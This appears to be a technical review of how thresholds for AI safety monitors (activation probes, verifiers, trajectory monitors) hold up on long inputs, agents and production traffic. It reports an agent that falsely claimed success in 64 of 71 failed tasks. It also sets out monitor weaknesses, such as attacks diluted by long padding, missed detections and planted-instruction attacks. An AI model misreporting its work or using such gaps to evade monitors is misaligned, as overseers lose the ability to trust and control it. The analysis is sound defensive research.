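Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested many aggregation rules on the same very long prompts, using thresholds chosen on short ones. Their probes read activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Nearly all of the 3,175 training examples were single short prompts, and none was long. They trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the run that did best on validation data.

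The team chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted sum of error rates on validation data that contained no long inputs. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions. Because the team did not fix a target false positive rate (FPR), each probe ended up with its own FPR on short prompts.

The test data included 33,132 short benign prompts about coding and 812 long ones. To make a long prompt, the team took a coding query from the short test set, had Gemini list related software repositories from memory, and put code from those repositories before or after the query. These prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For long attacks, the team placed a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository. They dropped 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because the same requests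 appeared in the training data.

| Probe | FPR, short inputs | FPR, long inputs | Long attacks missed | Effective number of looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% | 0.5 |
| Attention weighting | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% | 0 |
| Attention weighting, also trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% | 2.0 |
| Highest rolling attention average (selected) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 1.8 |
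| Design found by automated search | 0.1% | 1.72% | 4.76% | 17 |
| MultiMax, default number of heads | 0.3% | 7.76% | 0.4% | 27 |
| Highest moving average of linear scores | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% | 14 |
| Trained with attention, MultiMax in the test | 1.88% | 43.97% | 0.0% | 31 |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% | 153 |

The last column applies the earlier formula for the effective number of looks to the two FPRs, counting one short prompt as one look. For the 20-head MultiMax probe, one long prompt was as likely to cause a false alarm as 153 independent short prompts were to cause at least one. Some of these numbers are imprecise because the FPRs on short prompts are rounded. For the design found by automated search, the number could be anywhere from 12 to 35.

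The team selected the probe that takes the highest attention-weighted average over windows of 10 tokens. Its FPR rose only from 0.7% to 1.23% on long prompts (10 false alarms among 812). With so few alarms, the 95% confidence interval for the long FPR is about 0.6% to 2.3%, so the true rate may not have risen.

### How much of the increase comes from length

If tokens were independent and alike, the effective number of looks would equal the ratio of the two lengths. The paper's appendices don't give the prompts' token lengths, but the paper puts the short attacks at under 10,000 tokens. If the short benign prompts are also under 10,000 tokens, the long ones are at least 90 times as long. If the short ones average 1,000 tokens, the ratio is about 900.

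Starting from the selected probe's 0.7% FPR, independence would predict an FPR of 47% if the long prompts were 90 times as long as the short ones, and 99.8% if they were 900 times as long. The observed FPR was 1.23%, far below both predictions. The 20-head MultiMax probe's 153 looks would match independence if the short prompts averaged about 5,900 tokens. If the short prompts averaged fewer tokens than that, even this probe's false alarms grew more slowly than prompt length.

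This may be because every long benign prompt contains a short one. If the added code never set off an alarm and didn't change the scores of the original query, a probe that takes a maximum would have an effective number of 1. The selected probe's 1.8 therefore means that about 900,000 tokens of code caused about 0.8 times as many false alarms as one coding query. For the moving average, the code caused about 13 times as many as one query. These results look more like the earlier example of risky and harmless inputs than like a million independent draws.

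Window averaging alone can't explain the selected probe's stability, because a longer text has proportionally more windows as well as more tokens. Averaging over windows probably helps by suppressing isolated high scores in the code. Kramár and colleagues also trained a 20-head version of the rolling probe. Its FPR rose from 0.5% on short prompts to 1.0% on long ones when they used the highest rolling average, and from 0.4% to 6.53% when they used MultiMax.

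MultiMax has a further problem on long inputs because it adds the maxima of several heads. Suppose each head's harmless scores are independent and standard normal, and so are the heads. Going from 1,000 tokens to a million raises a head's average maximum from 3.2 to 4.9. The sum over 20 heads rises by about 32, which is 20 times its standard deviation at 1,000 tokens, whereas a single head's maximum rises by fewer than five of its own standard deviations. Adding heads averages out the noise in the maxima but not their upward drift, so a fixed threshold fails more badly. Real heads aren't independent, but this may be why 20 heads did so much worse than the default number.

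Chance in training also affects the effective number. Kramár and colleagues repeated the comparison with a weight of 1 on missed attacks instead of 5, which led to higher thresholds. The effective numbers barely changed for the selected probe (1.8) and the moving average (12), and rose to 190 for the 20-head MultiMax probe. But for the 20-head rolling probe tested with MultiMax, the short FPR fell from 0.4% to 0.21% while the long FPR rose from 6.53% to 19.33%. Raising a probe's threshold can't increase its FPR, so the new weighting must have selected a different training run. The two runs have effective numbers of about 17 and 102, despite having the same design and training data.

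### Two confounds in the Gemini comparison

Adding code changes an input's content as well as its length. Some repositories may contain networking or security code that resembles an attack more than the original query does. Activations may also behave differently hundreds of thousands of tokens into a prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, takes no maximum over token scores, yet it flagged 0.3% of the short benign prompts and 0.7% of the long ones. The 0.7% is only about six prompts, so this is weak evidence that the added code made the task harder. An experiment that added 10,000, 100,000 and 900,000 tokens of the same code to the same queries would show how false alarms grow with length.

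Content made a large difference elsewhere in the study. On harmless questions about cybersecurity, the moving-average probe had an FPR of 16.78% for single prompts and 75.41% for multi-turn conversations. The selected probe's rates were 6.71% and 11.48%. The conversations offer more chances of an alarm, but they also imitate attacks that build up gradually, and there were only about 60 of them.

The other confound is that each probe has one threshold for all inputs. The 20-head MultiMax probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long benign prompts. Its scores might separate attacks from benign code well at a higher threshold, or not at all.

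The second weighting cut the FPR on long inputs from 43.97% to 3.82% for the probe trained with attention and tested with MultiMax, while the share of long attacks missed rose only from zero to 2.16%. Much of the high FPR therefore seems to come from a threshold that is too low for long inputs. But the higher threshold also applied to short inputs, where the share of attacks missed rose from 8.35% to 24.13%. A separate threshold for long inputs could avoid that increase. The estimate is rough because the new weighting may have selected a different training run here as well.

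### Attention weighting on long inputs

In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe raised no false alarms on the 812 long benign prompts but missed 87.88% of the long attacks. Under the second weighting, it again raised none and missed 92.21%. These results show the opposite of their claim that the probe's softmax weighting "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts".

Dilution explains these misses. Suppose one harmful token has an attention score of $q$ and all other tokens have a score of 0. In an input of $n$ tokens, the harmful token's share of the weight is

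$$\frac{e^{q}}{e^{q}+n-1}$$

The token needs a $q$ of 6.9 to get half the weight among 1,000 tokens, and 13.7 among 900,000. Training on short inputs does not require a probe to produce the larger value. With a $q$ of 6.9, the token would get only 0.1% of the weight in the long input, and the probe's output would be close to its average for ordinary code.

The word "overtriggering" may be a slip, or a remnant of an earlier version of the probe. The same passage recommends MultiMax because it prevents a small harmful part from being diluted, which is a reason to expect fewer missed attacks rather than fewer false alarms. Attention could overtrigger in principle, if it gave most of its weight to alarming tokens and a long harmless text contained more of them. The published results show no sign of this in the probe trained on short inputs.

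Attention weighting can work on long inputs if the probe is trained on them. When the team added long examples to the training data, the share of long attacks missed fell to 1.34%, and the probe falsely flagged 1.17% of long benign prompts. Training then cost 22 times as much, largely because the activations of million-token prompts don't fit in the training hardware's memory. The selected probe did about as well without any long training examples.

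### The same linear probe with a mean and with a maximum

Anthropic's 2025 study isolates the effect of aggregation better than most comparisons. Cunningham and colleagues trained linear probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about building biological weapons. They trained their moving-average and mean probes identically and changed only the aggregation rule at test time, so any difference in performance comes from that rule.

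The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts, including 2,500 that outside testers had used to get harmful responses from a model. The experiment compared the probes with separate classifiers of different sizes. The mean probe did worse than the smallest classifier, which uses about 0.6% as much compute as the guarded model. The moving-average probe's performance fell between those of classifiers that use 2% and 9%.

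A probe that reads only one position did about as well. Cunningham and colleagues appended a question asking whether the conversation contained harmful biological information, and the probe read the activation at the question's last token. This produces one score per input, regardless of length, but the model has to process the extra text. In the study's illustrative figures, that adds 3% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 0.1% for the moving average.

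The Gemini study compared the same two rules and reached a different conclusion. Replacing the mean with the highest moving average cut the share of long attacks missed from 99.13% to 1.73%, but the extra false alarms raised the weighted test error from 6.18% to 8.63%. One likely reason for the different conclusions is that Anthropic's study used the AUROC variant with logarithmically spaced FPRs (log-space AUROC), which lets the threshold adapt to the test data, while Kramár and colleagues kept thresholds chosen on short inputs. A rule can rank harmful inputs above harmless ones and still raise far too many false alarms at a threshold carried over from shorter text.

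The two moving averages also differ in how much a single token can raise them, which affects their maxima. Anthropic applies a sigmoid to each token's score before averaging, so one token can raise the average by at most 0.5. Kramár and colleagues define theirs as an average of the raw scores, so the increase from one extreme token is limited only by that token's score.

### Requiring evidence in several windows

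*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, a study from April 2026, tries to reduce false alarms caused by isolated technical terms. It builds on the streaming probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, whose training gives the highest-scoring 16-token windows most of the weight. The new probe instead averages the eight highest windows:

$$z = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{t \in T_8} \bar z_t$$

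Here $\bar z_t$ is the average score of the window that ends at token $t$, and $T_8$ contains the end positions of the eight highest-scoring windows. Training pushes all eight scores up on harmful examples and down on harmless ones. For harmless examples, it also penalises variation among the window scores, with more weight on high-scoring windows. Applying this penalty to harmful examples too tended to make detection worse, probably because real attacks can have several separate harmful parts.

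The study reports a 35.55% gain in true positive rate over strong streaming probes at an FPR of 1% per exchange. This is probably a difference in percentage points, because the 16.80% gain the study also reports in log-space AUROC is exactly the difference between 65.35% and 82.15% in its results for Llama 3.1. The next table gives the log-space AUROC on the study's biology test sets.

| Training method | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen3 (8B) | Gemma 2 (9B) |
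|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rolling attention average | 56.5% | 55.2% | 73.2% |
| Softmax weighting of windows | 65.4% | 60.9% | 70.5% |
| Average of the eight highest windows | 78.8% | 77.7% | 82.9% |
| The same, with the variance penalty | 82.2% | 80.5% | 84.6% |

The rolling attention average, which did well on Gemini's long prompts, came last on two of the three models. It did worst on a set of harmful and harmless biology conversations, where it scored 19.6% on Llama 3.1 and the new probe scored 68.3%. The new probe beat softmax weighting by only 1.7 to 2.8 percentage points on chemistry, and it trailed the best of the other probes by up to 1.4 points on a broader collection of high-stakes conversations.

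Because the windows overlap, the requirement for several windows can't distinguish one extreme token from eight separate pieces of evidence. One token with a score of 160 among zeros raises the average of all 16 windows that contain it to 10, so the eight highest windows average 10, the same as the single highest. The rule's benefit more likely comes from how it changes the weights that the probe learns. Choosing only windows without shared tokens would come closer to the stated aim.

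In operation, the probe smooths the scores with an exponential moving average instead of averaging eight windows. Each new value gets a weight of 0.1, and an alarm still depends on the highest value the average reaches anywhere in the exchange. On independent scores, a weight of $\alpha$ reduces the variance by a factor of $(2-\alpha)/\alpha$, which is 19 for a weight of 0.1 and 3 for the 0.5 used in the two earlier studies. Detection got steadily worse as the weight increased from 0.1 to 0.7, which fits the theory that long passages need long averages.

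These results compare sensitivity at a given FPR. The study sets the threshold for a 1% FPR using the benign examples in each test set, so it doesn't test whether a threshold would keep the same FPR as inputs get longer. Its biology and chemistry exchanges average about 3,000 tokens, much shorter than Gemini's long prompts.

The probe still raises false alarms in long professional conversations full of technical terms, where many windows score high together. It also misclassified questions about strategy in *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. Every probe did worse on a set of 448 innocent prompts than on the main tests. Each prompt, such as a request to fix a typo or solve a crossword clue, contained a dangerous-sounding biological term. A fine-tuned language model used as a classifier showed a similar drop, so part of the problem comes from what detectors learn from their training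 data.

### GAVEL and combinations of concepts

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL, a monitor that combines many concepts as well as many tokens. A small recurrent network takes the activations of the open model Mistral-7B and estimates the probability of each of 23 concepts at each token. A concept counts as present in a conversation if its probability crosses the concept's threshold at any token. Nine Boolean rules, one for each kind of misuse, then combine the concepts. For example, the rule for fake tax officials requires both a threat and talk of taxes.

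For each kind of misuse, the team generated 500 benign conversations on closely related topics. GAVEL's false positive rate per conversation was 2% for election propaganda and tax scams and rounded to zero for the other seven. The team also ran it on 1,000 conversations from the public datasets UltraChat and DialogueSum.

| Method | FPR, related benign conversations (average) | FPR, UltraChat | FPR, DialogueSum |
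|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | Below 1% | 8.8% | 0.8% |
| Classifier trained on whole misuse categories | 7% | 3% | 0% |
| CAST | 60% | 2% | 61% |

CAST measures how far activations point along a learned direction for each kind of misuse. GAVEL was much better than the category classifier at distinguishing misuse from closely related benign conversations, but it raised nearly three times as many false alarms on UltraChat. Most conversations a monitor checks are ordinary, so the 8.8% false alarm rate matters more to an operator than the near-zero rates.

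Those near-zero rates also vary within the paper. For online shopping scams, the FPR is zero in the main results and 4% in a comparison with GPT-4. In an experiment on which activations to read, it is 14% for the type that GAVEL uses.

A high false positive rate on ordinary conversations is unsurprising given how the team set the thresholds. They held out 50 harmful conversations for each kind of misuse and 20 checked conversations for each concept, then chose thresholds by comparing true and false positive rates. They report no target FPR for ordinary conversations and no calibration step for the nine rules together. A threshold that suits one concept on 20 conversations doesn't limit how often that concept is falsely detected in a long conversation or how often at least one of the nine rules fires.

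The number of rules could explain the size of the UltraChat rate, since nine independent rules that each fire on 1% of benign conversations would together flag about 8.6%. But it can't explain the gap between the datasets, because the same nine rules ran on both.

A difference in length could explain the gap. If single concepts caused the false alarms, UltraChat conversations would need about 11 times as many independent chances to trigger one as DialogueSum conversations. But most of GAVEL's rules require two or more concepts, which can occur anywhere in the conversation, so false alarms from these rules can increase faster than length. Suppose a short conversation has a 1% chance of triggering each of two unrelated concepts by mistake. Both are triggered in 0.01% of short conversations. In conversations ten times as long, each is triggered in 9.6% and both in 0.9%, so a rule that requires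 both fires about 90 times as often. If one such rule caused all the false alarms, a less than fourfold difference in length would be enough to produce the gap.

An "and" rule therefore protects less against false alarms as conversations get longer, unless the monitor also requires the concepts to appear close together. It could do this with the shorter windows that Rozenfeld and colleagues mention as an option.

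The content of the conversations is at least as plausible an explanation. UltraChat contains instructional conversations, while DialogueSum contains everyday dialogues. Four of the nine rules require the model to be creating content, which AI assistants do routinely. The election rule requires only content creation and electoral politics, so a neutral article about an election would trigger it even if both concept detectors worked perfectly. CAST shows the opposite pattern, with far more false alarms on DialogueSum, so the differences between the datasets don't affect all methods the same way. The paper doesn't report the lengths of these conversations or the number of alarms from each rule, so its results can't separate the two explanations.

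Searching the whole conversation does help GAVEL detect misuse that is mixed with harmless text. When the team added large amounts of harmless text to harmful conversations, GAVEL still detected at least 86% of every kind of misuse, while GPT-4, judging the text alone, detected between 0% and 55%. The team didn't report GAVEL's false alarm rate on harmless conversations with the same padding.

GAVEL also has a continuous score that would make it easier to calibrate. For a rule that requires several concepts, this score is the geometric mean of their probabilities, so one missing concept lowers it sharply. An operator could calibrate the nine rules jointly by applying the min-P method to these scores on ordinary benign conversations.

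## Experiments on false alarms over whole trajectories

A monitor on a system that works in steps, such as an agent or robot, can raise a false alarm at every step. A trajectory is everything the system does from the start of a task to the end. Calibrating on the highest score in each benign trajectory should control the false positive rate (FPR) per trajectory. Several studies from 2026 tested how well this works. Some of their monitors use activations and others use a second model's judgements or ordinary logs, but the calibration is the same for all of them.

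### An image generator checked at 18 steps

Jing and colleagues monitored a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image over 18 steps, to catch it copying a training image before the copy was finished. They tried two measurements: how much the activations in one layer vary across channels, and an estimate of how strongly the diffusion model's output responds to small changes in its input. For each measurement, a small recurrent network turns the values so far into a score at every step.

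The experiment compared each of 25,000 generated images with its closest match in the training data. Of the generated images, 5,104 were clearly new and 2,881 were clearly copies. 766 of the new images were set aside, half to calibrate the thresholds and half to measure the false positive rate. The results were averaged over five random splits.

| Measurement | Calibration | FPR, 5% target | FPR, 10% target | FPR, 20% target |
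|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Each step, with Bonferroni | 1.7% | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Activations | Maximum over steps | 5.0% | 9.1% | 20.2% |
| Response to input | Each step, with Bonferroni | 2.1% | 4.5% | 7.6% |
| Response to input | Maximum over steps | 4.4% | 8.4% | 17.2% |

Calibrating the maximum used most or all of the permitted false positive rate (FPR), while Bonferroni used less than half of it. The difference comes from dependence between steps. With 383 calibration trajectories and a 5% target, Bonferroni sets each step's threshold at the highest calibration score for that step, and a new benign trajectory has a 1 in 384 chance of exceeding it. With 18 independent steps, the FPR would be 4.6%. The observed rates correspond to an effective number of looks of about 7 for the activation measurement and 8 for the other measurement. At the two looser targets, this number stays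 between 6 and 9.

Bonferroni left some of the allowed false-alarm rate unused, but this did little harm here because copies were easy to detect, and every method caught at least 99.4% of them. For the activation measurement at the 5% target, calibrating the maximum raised the alarm roughly one step earlier than Bonferroni. The main advantage of calibrating the maximum is still that it needs far fewer calibration trajectories.

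The conditions were close to ideal. Every trajectory came from the same frozen model and started from independent random noise, so the calibration and test trajectories were exchangeable by design. Jing and colleagues also left out 17,015 images that were neither clearly new nor clearly copied. These images made up two thirds of the model's output, and the false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover them.

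### Agents scored by another model

Sadhuka and colleagues tested three agents on six datasets of mathematics problems and general questions. After each step, a second model, called a verifier, estimated the probability that the agent would succeed. For some datasets the verifier was Claude Haiku 3.5, prompted to reply with a number, and for others it was a model trained to grade reasoning steps. Neither verifier used the agent's activations. A false alarm is a successful run that the monitor flags as failing.

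Sadhuka and colleagues show that flagging every run whose estimated chance of success drops below 1% doesn't guarantee an FPR of at most 1%, even when the estimates are perfect. Suppose the verifier correctly gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the rest a 50% chance. The first group is so large that it contains about half of all successful runs, so the rule has an FPR of about 50%.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, they compared four rules at a permitted FPR of 40%.

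| Score | Threshold | FPR per run | Failed runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's estimate | Flag below 40% | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated likelihood ratio | Based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated likelihood ratio | Calibrated on maxima | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's estimate | Calibrated on maxima | 12% | 36% |

Both calibrated rules kept the FPR within the limit on all six datasets. The FPR exceeded the limit on four of them with the threshold based on Ville's inequality, although only slightly in the case shown here.

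Sadhuka and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two rows to the likelihood ratio, which accumulates evidence faster than the verifier's latest estimate. Tied scores may explain part of the difference. If both scores were continuous, the same calibration rule should give them about the same FPR, but one was 12% and the other 31%. Claude Haiku probably outputs round numbers, and the resulting ties lower both the FPR and detection. Ties can't explain all of the difference, because the likelihood ratio also did better on the MATH dataset, where the verifier's scores are more finely graded. At a permitted FPR of 30% on MATH, the likelihood ratio flagged failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the other rules.

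A permitted FPR of 40% would be useless for a safety monitor. The verifiers were weak, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70, so the experiments support the calibration method but don't show that it would detect much at an FPR of 1%.

### An agent that operates a desktop computer

In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) monitored an agent that uses a desktop computer through mouse and keyboard. The agent fully solved 290 of 361 tasks. In 64 of the 71 failures, it claimed success at the end, so its own reports were unreliable for detecting failures.

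Their monitor uses logs and screenshots instead of activations. At each step it combines six signals, such as the number of tokens the agent writes, how unfamiliar the screen looks, and phrases like "not working" in the agent's written reasoning. It adds up the evidence with CUSUM and raises an alarm when the total reaches a fixed threshold.

Kumar and colleagues set the threshold with a procedure called Learn-then-Test, which starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, a binomial test on successful runs checks whether the FPR is convincingly below the target, and the procedure keeps the last threshold that passes. For a single threshold on a maximum, this is nearly the same as the order-statistic rule.

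| Target FPR per run | FPR on the calibration runs | FPR on held-out runs | Splits with an FPR above the target | Failures caught, held-out thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 24% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 5.6% | 4.5% | 41% |
| 20% | 15.9% | 14.0% | 6.5% | 56% |

The first column of results comes from the same runs used to choose the threshold, so it doesn't test how well the threshold works on new runs. With 290 successful runs and a 10% target, the binomial test permits at most 20 false alarms, and the chosen threshold gave 19. The held-out results are better evidence because they use separate runs for fitting, calibration and testing, over 200 random splits of the successful runs. The FPR exceeded the target in roughly 5% of splits, which is consistent with the procedure's 95% confidence level.

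Kumar and colleagues also tried a martingale, an e-process that accumulates evidence against the hypothesis that a run will succeed. With the false alarm limit set at 10%, it raised false alarms on 9.7% of 290 successful runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 14%. The measured rate is surprisingly close to the limit, because the limit applies even to runs that never end and these had at most 100 steps. The martingale's p-values must be valid given all earlier steps, which is hard to ensure when the steps of a task resemble each other. The martingale raised its alarms earlier than CUSUM but caught fewer failures.

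Some of CUSUM's success may come from run length. Failed runs were on average 2.4 times as long as successful ones, which gave the monitor more chances to flag them. A rule that raises an alarm at step 40 caught 34% of failures with an FPR of 6.9%, while CUSUM caught 42% with an FPR of 6.6% on the same runs. Length bins would remove this signal, so an operator should check whether long trajectories are riskier before correcting for length.

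When Kumar and colleagues replaced the agent's planning model with a stronger one, the calibration no longer held, and the FPR tripled at the same threshold. False alarms also reduced the share of tasks solved. With the FPR set at 10%, stopping every flagged run lowered that share from 80.3% to 72.3%.

### Constant and moving thresholds for robots

Podolinsky and colleagues used activations to predict when a robot would fail. Their probe reads one layer of the model that controls the robot, averages the activations over the tokens of each camera view and of the written instruction, and produces a failure score at every step. They compared three ways to set the threshold:

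- **Max-conformal** applies the conformal rule to the highest scores of successful runs and gives one constant threshold.
- **Learn-then-Test** also gives a constant threshold, but it has to meet two targets, one for the FPR and one for the share of failures caught before they happen.
- **Functional conformal** gives a threshold that changes with time, like the one in *Foresight*.

The comparison covered 14 simulated experiments, each with 66 to 90 successful calibration runs, and used FPR targets from 10% to 50%. On new runs of familiar tasks, max-conformal met its target in 57% to 71% of experiments, depending on the target. Learn-then-Test met it every time it returned a threshold. On unfamiliar tasks, Learn-then-Test met the target in 40% to 86% of the experiments where it returned a threshold. Podolinsky and colleagues report that the conformal baselines did so in at most 21%, so a moving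 threshold doesn't appear to have controlled false alarms on new tasks.

They argue that max-conformal can give a false sense of safety, but its results on familiar tasks are about what its guarantee allows, because the guarantee limits only the average FPR over possible calibration sets.

Learn-then-Test did better largely because it leaves a wider margin. It allows a 10% risk of error and divides that among 40 separate searches for a threshold. With 80 successful calibration runs and a 20% target, a threshold passes only if at most six runs (7.5%) cross it, whereas max-conformal would allow 15. An operator could get much of this protection by giving max-conformal a stricter target, but the monitor would then miss more failures.

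Learn-then-Test also returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 experiments for targets of 15% or more, and its success rates exclude those experiments. This probably inflates the rates, because the probe couldn't meet both targets in the excluded experiments. Returning no threshold is still useful, since the operator learns of the problem before deployment.

The study's main comparison of detectors can't isolate the effect of a moving threshold, because the detectors were also trained differently. On robot skills missing from training, the new probe with a constant threshold detected more failures early than the best previous learned detector with a moving threshold.

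### An audit of activation monitors

Gao tested whether activation monitors with good AUROCs could support a reliable alarm, using four tasks. The first is to recognise high-stakes inputs, using data from McKenzie and colleagues. The second is to predict whether a small Llama model will refuse a request. The other two involve agents, which face planted instructions in AgentDojo and work in a web browser in ST-WebAgentBench.

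The audit used the order-statistic rule to set thresholds that should, with 95% confidence, keep the FPR to at most 5% or 10%. Each threshold was fixed before the test results were examined.

In AgentDojo, the monitor reads an activation just after the agent receives the planted instructions, before it acts on them, and predicts whether the agent will carry out the attacker's goal. The agent attempts each case ten times. Gao sets a case's benign score to the highest monitor score among the attempts where the agent stayed safe, and its harmful score to the highest among those where it obeyed the attacker. Of 82 test cases, 31 had both kinds of attempt, so they contribute both a benign and a harmful score.

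Every attempt here contains an attack, and "benign" means that the attack failed. Some operators would welcome an alarm in that case, so these FPRs don't show how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary work.

| Task | AUROC | Benign calibration units | FPR and share caught, 5% limit | FPR and share caught, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 0.945 | 69 inputs | 1.0%, 50% | 2.0%, 65% |
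| Refusals | 0.934 | 372 requests | 1.8%, 72% | 8.7%, 78% |
| AgentDojo | 0.803 | 100 cases | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.874 | 23 task templates | No threshold | No threshold |

The table covers monitors that use activations alone. Gao separates three reasons why a good AUROC may not lead to a good alarm.

The 23 independent benign templates in ST-WebAgentBench were too few for either limit. The test runs alone supplied 2,237 scores, but all scores from one template count as a single unit, so more steps from the same templates would not have helped.

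The 69 high-stakes calibration inputs were barely enough for a 5% false-alarm limit, so the threshold had to be the highest benign score. A new benign input exceeds that threshold only 1.4% of the time on average, and the monitor caught half of the high-stakes inputs.

A second AgentDojo monitor averages the activations over the agent's whole request. It had an AUROC of 0.92 when Gao counted each attempt separately, but it caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the 5% limit and only four at the 10% limit. An AUROC can be this high even if a few benign scores exceed nearly all the harmful ones, and those few scores determine a strict threshold. Taking the highest score over several safe attempts also makes a case more likely to include one of these high benign scores.

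More calibration data can't fix poor separation. For refusals, detection reached only 75% even when Gao used an ordinary 5% threshold without the margin for 95% confidence. Training can help, but not reliably. When Gao trained one refusal monitor to do well at FPRs of up to 10%, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81% with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% limit reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

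Separation may not explain the whole result for the averaging monitor. At the 10% limit, its threshold should have caused about four false alarms among the 75 benign test cases, but it caused none. A result this low would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the threshold may have been too high for the test cases.

**A shift between calibration and test.** The main AgentDojo monitor erred in the other direction. For the 10% limit, the rule set the threshold at the fifth highest of 100 calibration maxima, which should also cause about four false alarms in 75 cases. There were 14, an FPR of 18.7%. Gao calculates that a result at least this high would occur by chance only 0.17% of the time. The calibration and test cases came from different user tasks but had the same agent and type of attack.

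Activations probably did not cause the shift, because a monitor that used only visible information raised as many false alarms (15, or 20.0%) as one that combined visible information with activations. The result also depends on the alarm unit. When Gao recalibrated the combined monitor for one, three or five attempts per case, its false positive rate was between 10.6% and 11.8%, compared with 20.0% for ten attempts.

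None of the four tasks met Gao's standard for a valid alarm, which also required catching at least 80% of harmful units at both limits. That standard is stricter than many uses would need. At the 5% limit, adding activations to visible information still raised detection from 38% to 64% for high-stakes inputs and from 61% to 72% for refusals. It brought no reliable improvement on either agent benchmark. The agent results rest on few cases, and AgentDojo had 38 harmful ones, just short of the 40 Gao had planned for.

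### Streams that outlast the calibration

An operator could watch for shifts like the one in AgentDojo by comparing recent scores with older ones. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, a June 2026 study, tested several detectors of this kind on four safety classifiers. The detectors mainly monitor the classifiers' output scores rather than activations.

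Its basic detector compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample and raises an alarm if the largest gap between their cumulative distributions exceeds a threshold. False alarms are now counted per stream of inputs, and a stream has one if the detector raises any alarm before the traffic changes. The threshold is the 97th percentile of the largest gaps recorded in each of 50 benign streams.

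This threshold controls false alarms only for streams of the length used in calibration. If the FPR is 5% on streams of 50 separate windows, and successive stretches of 50 are independent, it rises to 40% after 500 windows and 99.4% after 5,000. An earlier version of the study used a rule that covered each window separately. According to the revised paper, such a rule exceeds its permitted false-alarm rate over a long period.

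Even at the calibrated length, 50 streams are too few to set the threshold precisely. The basic detector's FPR ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% across classifiers, each tested on 200 benign streams. Calibration error alone could produce this spread. The 97th percentile of 50 values lies between the second and third highest, and a threshold at the second highest can easily have a true FPR anywhere from 0.5% to 10.6%.

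The study also tested a scan martingale, which needs no separate threshold for each classifier. Its FPR was between 0.0% and 1.0% on the same number of benign streams. These rates are empirical, and the study gives no guarantee that they hold for streams of any length. A related betting test in the study would have such a guarantee if the average benign score were known exactly, but the study estimates that average from 500 scores and uses the same scores for the benign part of the monitored stream. The scan martingale also uses these 500 scores as its reference, so both detectors could raise more false alarms on fresh traffic.

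More varied inputs also raise the number of false alarms. In the study, the basic detector's FPR rose 5.4-fold on mixed traffic unless the operator recalibrated the threshold on that traffic.

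## Thresholds in monitors that serve real users

The most detailed public account of an activation monitor on live traffic is *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2026. Their system screens for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they report that it refused 0.05% of production queries. Google has confirmed that probes run in user-facing versions of Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues give no production rates.

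### How Anthropic trained and calibrated its probe

Anthropic's probe is linear and reads the activations of every layer at once. In training, it averages its raw scores over 16 tokens, which gives a smoothed score $\bar z_t$ at each position $t$. The error at that position then counts with weight

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is a temperature, which Anthropic set to 1, not a threshold. In a harmless exchange, a position with a smoothed score of 3 gets about 148 times the weight of one with a score of −2. Training therefore mainly lowers the highest peaks in harmless text, which cause false alarms. In a harmful exchange, the same weighting means the probe can give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty.

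Cunningham and colleagues also tried training on the running maximum, but that probe missed more attacks. They note that each update then depends on a single position, which can make training difficult. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens also did worse.

The monitors were compared at thresholds where each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. About 1.4% of a set of recorded attacks got past the probe, slightly more than got past a fine-tuned version of the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often.

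The 0.1% is a refusal rate rather than a pure false positive rate (FPR), because real chat logs can contain harmful requests. The probe comparisons also used texts cut off at 20,000 tokens. If every 20,000 tokens carried an independent 0.1% chance of an alarm, the rate would reach 1% at 200,000 tokens and 4.9% at a million. The Gemini experiments suggest slower growth for a well-designed probe, but a threshold set on texts of up to 20,000 tokens is not guaranteed to keep the same rate on longer ones.

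### From WildChat to production traffic

Anthropic measured the refusal rates of four systems on production traffic, so its results show how well a WildChat threshold carries over.

| System | Threshold setting | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.1% on WildChat | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.1% on WildChat | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 0.1% on WildChat for the second stage alone | 0.036% |
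| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | Not published | 0.050% |

The first two systems had the same nominal setting, but one refused almost twice as many production queries as the other. They guarded different Claude models, so differences in traffic may explain part of the gap. An operator can't infer the refusal rate in production from a public dataset.

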